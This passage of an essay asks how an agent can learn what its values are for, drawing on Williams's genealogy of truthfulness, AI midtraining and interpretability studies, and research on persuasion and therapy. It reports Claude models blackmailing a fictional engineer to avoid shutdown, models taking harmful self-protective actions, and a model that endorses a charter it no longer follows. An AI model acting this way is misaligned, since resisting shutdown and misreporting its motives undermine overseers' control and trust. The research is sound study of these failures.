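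Williams told a similar story about truthfulness. In it, a small group of people can talk but not write. A man up a tree can see a leopard that the people below can't, and tomorrow someone else will be in the better position, so they all gain by sharing what they know. Sharing works only if they take care to get things right and then say what they believe. But each of them will sometimes gain by keeping quiet or lying, for instance after finding a tree full of ripe fruit. If they were all honest only when it benefited them, they couldn't trust each other when it mattered most. The group therefore needs people who value truthfulness for its own sake.

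*Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) uses the term "self-effacing functionality" for practices that serve their function only because people engage in them for other reasons. A man who tells the truth to keep the group's information reliable might lie when he thinks one lie would do no harm, so a man who can't bear to lie is more useful to the group. If Williams is right, an honest person will probably explain her honesty by saying that lying is wrong, not by saying what honesty is for. Unlike the defensive attitudes Herek described, her honesty could survive her learning its function, as long as the function didn't become her reason for telling the truth.

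A plausible story is not evidence of what happened. Williams's story shows that a group with certain needs would benefit from truthfulness, but real people may have come to value it for other reasons. Rival stories are also easy to invent. Thrift might have begun among farmers who needed reserves for bad harvests, or in villages where showing off made the neighbours envious. These stories give thrift different functions, and neither is evidence against the other. Facts about real farmers could make one story more convincing, but those facts would then support the conclusion without the story.

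The philosopher Miranda Fricker thinks we don't need the imaginary past. As Queloz reports her view, the "origin" in such a story is a metaphor for whatever is most basic in the practice today, so we can study a clear present-day example instead. For truthfulness, that might be a stranger giving someone correct directions to the station. Queloz replies that genealogy is uniquely suited to self-effacing functions. The stranger may only want to give the right answer, so examining her motive wouldn't reveal why people need truthfulness. Even so, the genealogy gives the woman's friend only a possible function to test.

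Even a true account of a value's origin may not reveal its present function, as with the thrift of Allport's miser.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

A model's training data is a much better historical record than a person's memory. But examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one value, so reading them may not reveal which value the model learned.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an example about cheese. Some AI companies write a constitution, or model spec, for their models and then fine-tune them on examples of the behaviour it describes. Li and colleagues added a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trains on many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

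Researchers wrote two specs for the same set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explained the preferences by saying that the model valued affordable, accessible things, and the other by saying that it valued American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

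The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in areas the cheese conversations had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect on models that had not trained on the cheese conversations.

The same expressed preference can therefore reflect different values, which can be distinguished by looking at choices in a new domain. Someone who had only heard the two models talk about cheese could not have known which was which, but she could have found out by asking each to choose between a cheap foreign car and an expensive American one. However, as with the dislike of expensive weddings, this would trace the preference to a broader value without showing what that value was for.

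The effect is also less dependable than the original experiment suggests. Documents that praise affordable things might make a model favour them whatever it thinks about cheese. To separate the two influences, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

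where *T* is how strongly a model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose a model favours affordable things 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% after the cheese conversations, 60% after the documents and 80% after both. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.20. This is the part of the change that appears only when the model has both the preference and the explanation.

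Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.199, for affordability in Mistral Nemo, but the same model's interaction for American values was only 0.010. Llama had the opposite pattern, with 0.160 for American values and −0.040 for affordability. The researchers trained each model only once, and they couldn't copy the original experiment exactly because some of its data and code were not public. Their results suggest that an explanation in the training data sometimes changes what a model learns from examples, but that this effect shouldn't be assumed in any particular case.

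### What 164 examples can do

Baines and colleagues also built a larger experiment in an imaginary world of trading ships, where a model decides which crew gets each voyage. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on documents about how dispatchers choose crews. One copy's documents described dispatchers who followed a charter for allocating voyages fairly, while another's described dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

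These examples fit both motives, just as the woman's behaviour on an ordinary day fits both possible functions of her thrift. The researchers then tested the models on voyages for which the two motives favoured different crews. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. In this case, an observer who had read the documents could have predicted how each model would usually choose.

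The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. These few examples outweighed documents containing 190 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even someone who had read the whole training record would have been badly wrong about both models if they had judged by how much text favoured each motive.

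Asking the charter model would not have corrected the mistake. The version trained on the 164 examples no longer followed the charter, but in ordinary conversation it discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the version that still did. Its self-report matched most of its history but not its behaviour. Similarly, a woman might keep repeating her family's sayings about thrift long after she had started spending freely.

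In another version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for correct choices instead of showing it examples. In its written reasoning, the charter-trained model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the profitable crew. The researchers aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

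Google DeepMind researchers saw a similar gap when they trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its own good traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably display them in conversation.

The documents can still matter. Baines and colleagues separately tested whether models would take harmful actions to protect themselves. In Qwen2.5 models trained on documents explaining why such actions were wrong, 2% of conflicting examples raised the rate of harmful behaviour from 6% to 31%. Without those documents, the rate was 65%. The shipping experiment also used an invented world and mostly one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones it copied. The experiment is still a clear case in which a small part of the record mattered more than the rest.

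### Training a model again with a different past

Nobody can repeat the woman's childhood without the winter of cold rooms, but researchers can do something similar with a model by changing one part of its training and seeing what difference that makes.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this approach to investigate why earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. The models often explained that being shut down would stop them from pursuing the goal they had been given. The researchers considered three explanations based on the models' history:

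- Their safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Other training, such as training for ability, had produced it as a side effect.
- Their safety training had not covered such situations, so they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely right. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools and took no actions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

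If they are right, the blackmail had an origin but perhaps no function in Wright's sense. The models would have absorbed the pattern from other people's stories, not learned it because it achieved something during training, and the scenario would have brought it out. The models' own explanation, that blackmail would let them keep pursuing their goal, may correctly describe what it would do in the scenario. That is closer to a function in Cummins's sense, and it doesn't explain why the models had the disposition. Similarly, a woman who hoards food because the characters in her favourite novels do might mistakenly say she is preparing for a shortage.

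Kutasov and colleagues also compared training on good actions alone with training that included the reasons for them. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a chance to do something unethical. Its rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A 3-million-token dataset of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as a dataset of about 85 million tokens that closely resembled the tests.

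The reasons in a model's training data can influence what it does later, so they are evidence about why it behaves as it does. But the model may not be able to report those reasons accurately. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. If a developer asked only the first question, the answer might reflect what the model had read about Claude.

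Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had generalized best, so their results are consistent with this. Still, poor generalization means that even a complete record of the reasons a developer taught to a model is weak evidence that those reasons guide the model in an unfamiliar situation.

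### Looking for causes inside a model

Lindsey's post also argues that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, because their written reasoning leaves out more of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. His team therefore examines models' activations to investigate why they misbehave.

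Karvonen and colleagues tested how much such tools help to explain behaviour. They needed a large set of behaviours whose causes they could check, so they built an automated system called CHIVE to find them. It works in four steps:

1. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
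3. An AI investigator edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs between 5 and 15 such experiments.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation examined a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A function in a user's program, randomNum(max, min), returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given the inputs 10 and 2. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, usually as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

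Some causes were harder to guess. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. An AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

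- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes an activation in words.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation into many separate features, each with a label.

None of the tools produced better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This was true for both main models studied, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

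The tools sometimes provided useful clues. For the randomNum mistake, the natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor to see that the names were misleading. But other outputs missed the relevant information or suggested the wrong conclusion. The outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but rarely described a causal link between them. An AI judge found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

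A brain scan of the woman could have the same problem. If it showed that she thought of her sister whenever she refused a taxi, her sister's disapproval might be keeping her thrifty, or she might think of her sister whenever money comes up and would refuse the taxi anyway. To tell which, her friend would still need to find out what she did when her sister couldn't see her spending.

### How far the result carries

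The same kinds of tools had helped investigators in tests like AuditBench, which use models fine-tuned to have hidden habits. Karvonen and colleagues think this training leaves obvious traces, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Something in the prompt caused the behaviours that CHIVE found, so there was no similarly obvious trace to notice.

Most of these behaviours were also fairly simple. The tools may be more useful for sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which might have a clearer representation inside the model. The researchers let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Tools that alter activations or analyse the model's parameters might do better.

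Developers most want such tools when they can't run a clean experiment. Anthropic has used them to support statements about what a model knew, for example that its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think that detecting such a state can be valuable in itself. But these statements often imply a causal claim, for instance that a model took a shortcut only because it thought the shortcut was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence" until experiments support them.

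Tools that look inside a model can also suggest an explanation that researchers then check by other means, such as examining part of the model's history. In one earlier case, a model answered an English question in Russian, and the natural-language autoencoder pointed towards a fault in the training data. Someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. However, Karvonen and colleagues reviewed this and three similar cases and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

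Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on conversations from a new source and questions with planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. They did nearly as well as Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task. But when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on data about themselves and each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training had apparently taught them facts about a model's behaviour that an outsider could learn equally well, so their improvement was not evidence of privileged access.

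CHIVE was not designed to find out what a behaviour is for. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a testable claim about behaviour, and exclude the training that produced the behaviour. Something in the prompt causes Gemma's mistake about random numbers, but the mistake presumably has no purpose. Even with a perfect tool of this kind, we would learn what triggers a value, such as the sight of a taxi fare, but not what the value does for the agent.

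### Values that change together

Activations have been more useful for predicting how one value affects others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned separate copies of four open models, each to follow a single value, and used dilemmas to measure how the training changed adherence to the other values. They cite research in which training models to be more empathetic had the unexpected side effect of making them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

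They then tried to predict these effects before training. The simplest method compared written descriptions of the values, assuming that training on one value would strengthen others with similar descriptions. Its predictions correlated at only 0.05 with the real effects. A better method gave a model answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, then recorded the average difference between the activations the two sets produced. When the researchers compared values by these differences, the best correlation was about 0.45. The highest possible correlation for any method of this type was 0.89.

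Looking inside the models therefore revealed connections that the descriptions did not. But some of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour, because comparing only the text of the example answers also worked much better than comparing the descriptions.

Such connections could provide clues to a value's function. If training a model to be less thrifty also made it less cautious, its thrift might be related to avoiding danger. If the same training made it less loyal, its thrift might have more to do with other people. But values can also change together just because the model learned them from the same kinds of examples. And as with Millikan's accidental double, two models could have identical activations and still have acquired a value for different reasons.

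The two versions of the charter model would be a good test for these tools. Both endorse the charter in conversation, but only one usually follows it, and the researchers know which 164 examples caused the difference. If a tool could identify which model is which from their activations while they only talk about the charter, it would provide information about their motives that their self-reports do not.

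## How should an agent with conflicting values use a doubtful account of their functions?

The thrifty woman's friend is behind on the rent now, but testing what the woman's thrift is for could take months. Meanwhile she has only her own account of it, which may be wrong. How far she should rely on that account depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. Behaviour therapists have measured something similar by comparing treatments that do and don't fit the function of a behaviour, and psychologists by comparing persuasive arguments that do and don't fit people's motives.

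### What a wrong account costs

Suppose a boy hits himself because it gets him out of schoolwork. A therapist who thinks he wants attention might make him sit alone whenever he hits himself, which would give him the break he was after.

Hurl, Wightman and colleagues (2016), in *Does a pre-intervention functional assessment increase intervention effectiveness?*, combined 19 studies in which the same people received two treatments, only one of them based on an assessment of what their behaviour was for. The treatments based on an assessment reduced problem behaviour more, with an effect size of 0.85. That is large by psychologists' standards, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.42 to 1.27. A wrong account may reduce a treatment's effectiveness by even more than this, because a treatment chosen without an assessment can still fit the function by luck.

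*Assessment and Treatment of Maladaptive Behaviors*, a review of research on developmental disabilities, found that the method of assessment made no difference to how well treatment worked. This is surprising, since questionnaires and experiments often disagree about what a behaviour is for. Perhaps many treatments still work when the therapist is slightly wrong about the function. Or therapists may save experiments for their hardest patients, which would hide the benefit of experiments.

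Research on persuasion is closer to the woman's case, because it deals with attitudes. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments involving 206,482 participants. Messages that matched people's goals, needs or values were more persuasive than the alternatives, with an average correlation of 0.20, roughly half the size of the effect on problem behaviour. The results varied a great deal, and the researchers estimate that about one matching effect in ten is −0.20 or worse, meaning the matched message clearly backfires.

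Matched messages had an average advantage of 0.30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only 0.17 over generic ones. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from avoiding a message that does harm. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the benefit from the harm by including a neutral message. They showed 1,101 Americans an advertisement for an invented crime-reduction charity, with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. They estimated that, compared with the neutral version, the conservative version lowered moderate liberals' opinion of the charity by 1.05 standard deviations, while the liberal version raised it by only 0.07. Across most of the political spectrum, the neutral version did about as well as the matched one or better.

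The researchers designed these advertisements to provoke a reaction, so most mismatches probably do less harm. Still, if the woman's thrift keeps her close to her family, a reserve fund would merely fail to help, while a large cheque that her sister hears about could do real damage.

### Guessed motives and reported ones

Efforts to interest conservatives in protecting the environment have had mixed results. In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016), Wolsko and colleagues found that appeals to values such as patriotism narrowed the gap between conservatives and liberals. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (2023), Kim, Hammond and Milfont tested messages about loyalty, authority and purity on 705 Americans and found no benefit. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026), Voit, Twardawski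 and Fischer failed to replicate the 2016 result in two studies.

These researchers chose their messages according to what conservatives are thought to value. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments with 3,455 people and found that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for climate policies. Messages based on the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. But wrong guesses can't explain every failure. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) matched messages to the moral principles that 715 Americans endorsed and still found no gain, although people rated mismatched messages as less effective.

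There is some evidence that people's own reports of their motives are useful. In the other experiment by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, 689 Americans rated six reasons for volunteering, such as helping their career or learning something new. They then read about a volunteer job at a recycling plant. For most of them, the description included a drawback that undermined one of the six reasons. For example, people who wanted to learn might read that the supervisor sometimes gave inaccurate information. Intentions to volunteer were 0.27 standard deviations lower when the drawback undermined a reason the person had rated above their own average than when it undermined a less important one.

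Nearly everyone rated learning highly, so that drawback might have been worse than the others. But when the researchers looked at each drawback separately, the results went the same way in 32 of 36 comparisons. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar finding by Clary and Snyder, whose videos promoting volunteering persuaded people more when they addressed a person's highest-rated reason rather than the lowest-rated one. So people's reports predicted what would attract them or put them off, which is what the woman needs from her account of her thrift. It is less certain whether such reports could do the same for a value someone had held for thirty years.

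A correct account doesn't make up for a poor proposal, either. In an experiment by Petty and Wegener that Carpenter and colleagues also describe, matching a message to people's motives made strong arguments more persuasive but weak arguments less persuasive. If the woman's thrift is for security, she will probably notice at once when a reserve is too small.

### Weighing her answer

The woman can treat her answer, "security", as one piece of evidence about what her thrift is for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that security and family closeness are the only possibilities and start out equally likely. If her thrift is for security, the chance that she would say so is 0.8. If it is for family closeness, the chance that she would say "security" is still 0.6, because saving for a rainy day is a respectable and familiar reason.

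Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these chances:

1 × (0.8 / 0.6) = 1.33

Odds of 1.33 to 1 equal a probability of 1.33 / 2.33, or 57%. Her answer has made security only slightly more likely, because she would probably have given it in either case. A less conventional answer could be stronger evidence. Suppose she had a 0.05 chance of saying "so my sister won't think I'm showing off" if her thrift was for security, and a 0.2 chance if it was for her family. That answer would raise the probability of family closeness from 50% to 80%.

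Now suppose that someone guarantees her income and her thrift doesn't ease. The chance of this is 0.3 if it is for security and 0.8 if it is for her family, since a guaranteed income is an imperfect test. The odds become

1.33 × (0.3 / 0.8) = 0.5

which is a probability of 33% for security. One imperfect observation has outweighed her own account.

This calculation can go wrong in two ways. One is counting the same evidence repeatedly. If she says "security" on ten different days and multiplies the odds by 1.33 each time, the probability rises to about 95%. But if she is repeating a proverb, the last nine answers add almost no evidence to the first.

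The other is to leave out a possibility. Suppose she adds a third, that her thrift is now just a habit, and starts with all three equally likely. Suppose also that a habit would lead her to say "security" with probability 0.6 and would survive the guarantee with probability 0.9. The same evidence, which had seemed to favor family closeness, now leaves security at 19%, family closeness at 38% and habit at 43%.

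### Choosing a settlement

She can use the two original possibilities to compare ways of settling the conflict. The table lists scores, also invented, from 0 to 10 for how well each way would serve both her generosity and the real function of her thrift. The last three columns give the average score when the probability of security is 57%, 33% or 95%.

| Settlement | If thrift is for security | If thrift is for family | At 57% | At 33% | At 95% |
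|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside a reserve, then pay the rent | 10 | 2 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Help in ways her family approves of | 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Do some of each | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Run a trial, then choose | 9 | 7 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 8.9 |

If she chose between only the first two settlements, her answer would favour the reserve and the rent. After the income guarantee, she should prefer to offer a spare bed or mend the friend's kitchen. Doing some of each beats both settlements at 57% and at 33%, though it is never the best option for someone who knows the function. This compromise resembles the neutral advertisement, which did well because it didn't offend anyone.

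In the trial, she sets aside a reserve, pays one month's rent without promising more, and notices what bothers her afterwards. She might worry about the money or dread her sister's next phone call. In the table, the trial is assumed to reveal the function and loses one point for delay and trouble. On these numbers, it is the best choice when the probability of security is between 17% and 83%. Outside that range, she is already sure enough of the function that the information isn't worth the delay and trouble.

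A real trial would reveal less, so the range would be narrower. The trial must also be reversible, because discovering a mistake doesn't help her if she can't correct it. She can stop after paying one month's rent, but she can't easily recover a year's rent or undo a quarrel with her mother.

Some functions also won't show up in a short trial. Her sister may comment on the gift within a week, but the woman herself might not lose her job for ten years. If she spends her savings and feels fine for three months, she has learned little about whether she needed them for protection. She therefore has a reason to keep some reserve even if family closeness looks like the more likely function.

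### Asking each side what it protects

Some therapists would have the woman put questions directly to her thrift. In Internal Family Systems, which the family therapist Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, clients treat their conflicting impulses as "parts" of themselves. The therapist might ask her to concentrate on the part that refuses to spend, notice how she feels towards it, and set aside any irritation. She then asks the part what its job is and what it fears would happen if it stopped. In this theory, many parts protect the person from old pain, so the therapist looks for a safer way to provide that protection instead of trying to get rid of the part.

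Coherence therapy, developed by Bruce Ecker and Laurel Hulley, is based on the idea that a symptom persists because the person once learned something that makes it seem necessary. The therapist may ask the client to imagine a familiar situation without the symptom and notice what feels wrong. The woman could imagine paying for a taxi without hesitating. She might also complete the sentence "If I spent money freely, then…" several times, until an answer surprises her. Once she has put the hidden belief into words, the therapist helps her find experiences that contradict it.

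The evidence that these methods help people is limited. In a trial that Nancy Shadick and colleagues published in 2013, 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either a programme based on Internal Family Systems or education about their illness. Those in the programme reported less pain and better physical function afterwards. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues later treated 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder. A month after treatment, most no longer met the criteria for the disorder, but the study had no comparison group. The published support for coherence therapy is mainly case reports.

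Even a strong trial wouldn't show that the clients' accounts were true. People may improve because a therapist listens to them kindly, or because they expect to improve. A wrong account can also lead to a settlement that works. Suppose the woman decides her thrift is for security and builds a large reserve. Her frugal family admires the reserve, and she feels calmer about helping her friend. She would naturally think she had been right about security, although she actually needed her family's approval.

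Researchers could test clients' accounts more directly by comparing settlements based on them with settlements based on other plausible accounts, much as the studies in Hurl and colleagues' review compared treatments. If clients did equally well with both, the accuracy of their accounts would not explain the benefit.

The questions can also suggest the answer. "What are you protecting her from?" assumes that the thrift protects her from something, and a helpful client will probably think of a danger. In the choice-blindness experiments, explaining an attitude sometimes shifted it, so she may come to fear whatever danger she names. A therapist could reduce this risk by asking neutral questions, accepting "nothing" as an answer, and writing down the client's own ideas before suggesting any.

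I think these methods are most useful for finding possibilities to test. While imagining the taxi, the woman might picture her brother's face and realise that she enjoys being the sensible one. That wouldn't prove that her thrift is for feeling superior, but she has to think of that function before she can test it.

### Replacing several values with one

The woman could look for a simpler value that covers both thrift and generosity, instead of reconciling the two. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes this as coming to see existing values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare. He compares this process to the way general relativity absorbed Newton's physics.

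A simpler value can settle cases that the old ones leave open. Someone with separate rules about honesty and kindness may have no way to choose between them, or even to decide what counts as a lie. A single broader value can answer both questions. Ngo thinks agents balance this simplicity against "conservatism", his term for preserving the values and goals they already have.

The danger is that the old value may stop mattering in its own right. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He is mainly concerned that advanced AI systems could change in a similar way. For example, a system that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value gaining power over the world. He acknowledges that this idea is very speculative.

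This kind of simplification often relies on an account of function. If the woman decides that her thrift is just a way to get security, she may replace it with a concern for security. If she is wrong, she will give up whatever kept her close to her family and will no longer have the value that would have made her hesitate. So she should be much surer of her account before simplifying her values than before running a trial.

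Several commenters on Ngo's essay doubted that simplification removes the old values. One argued that a simplified set of values is only a map of the real ones, which remain "unchanged, hiding", so a person who follows the map against the real values will probably feel bad. Another thought that many self-described utilitarians have a verbal part of the mind that fights with other parts and sometimes suppresses them. If these commenters are right, the woman could say that only security matters to her and still dread her sister's phone calls.

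One commenter in the same discussion suggested pruning any value that other values always outweigh, since this saves the agent effort without changing its choices. If the value occasionally affects a choice, the agent can keep a version that becomes active only in those cases. The woman could, for instance, stop worrying about small gifts but remain careful with large ones. This is sensible if she can foresee every case. But if she has had a good salary for ten years, she may never have faced the situation in which her thrift would have changed her choice.

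### When the function remains unknown

The woman may still not know what her thrift is for, but that is no reason to assume it is useless. Fiji's seafood taboo, for example, can protect babies whether or not their mothers know the risks. Keeping a useless value usually does a little harm at a time, while dropping a useful one may do no visible harm until it is needed.

But this argument can't justify keeping every value unchanged, because people could make the same argument for any old prejudice. Keeping her thrift at full strength could also lead to her friend's eviction. A reasonable compromise is to make a limited exception, such as paying her friend's rent this month, and otherwise stay thrifty. If nothing gets worse, she can make larger exceptions, though some harms take years to appear.

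Finding the function may not settle the matter either, if she values thrift for its own sake. One of Ngo's commenters imagined a similar case, in which someone wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute and then learns what the gear does for the whole machine. The commenter saw no reason why this knowledge should change what the person wants. Ngo replied that the person might realise they had cared about whichever gear moves the piston, and be happy to see the original replaced by a copy.

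The woman can ask herself a version of this question. Would she still mind throwing away a good coat if her savings were safe for life and her family would love her however much she spent? If not, thrift was probably a means to those ends, and she can replace it with anything else that secures them. If she would mind, she may value avoiding waste for itself, in which case no reserve fund or family blessing will fully satisfy her. Her answer is also a self-report, but about what she cares about now, which people seem to report more accurately than what a value is for.

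Learning where a value came from can give a person a reason to change it. If a woman found that she was thrifty mainly to look down on her brother, she might be ashamed and want to be less thrifty. But the shame would come from her other values, such as kindness. Another woman could make the same discovery, stop sneering at her brother, and go on mending her coats because she hates waste.
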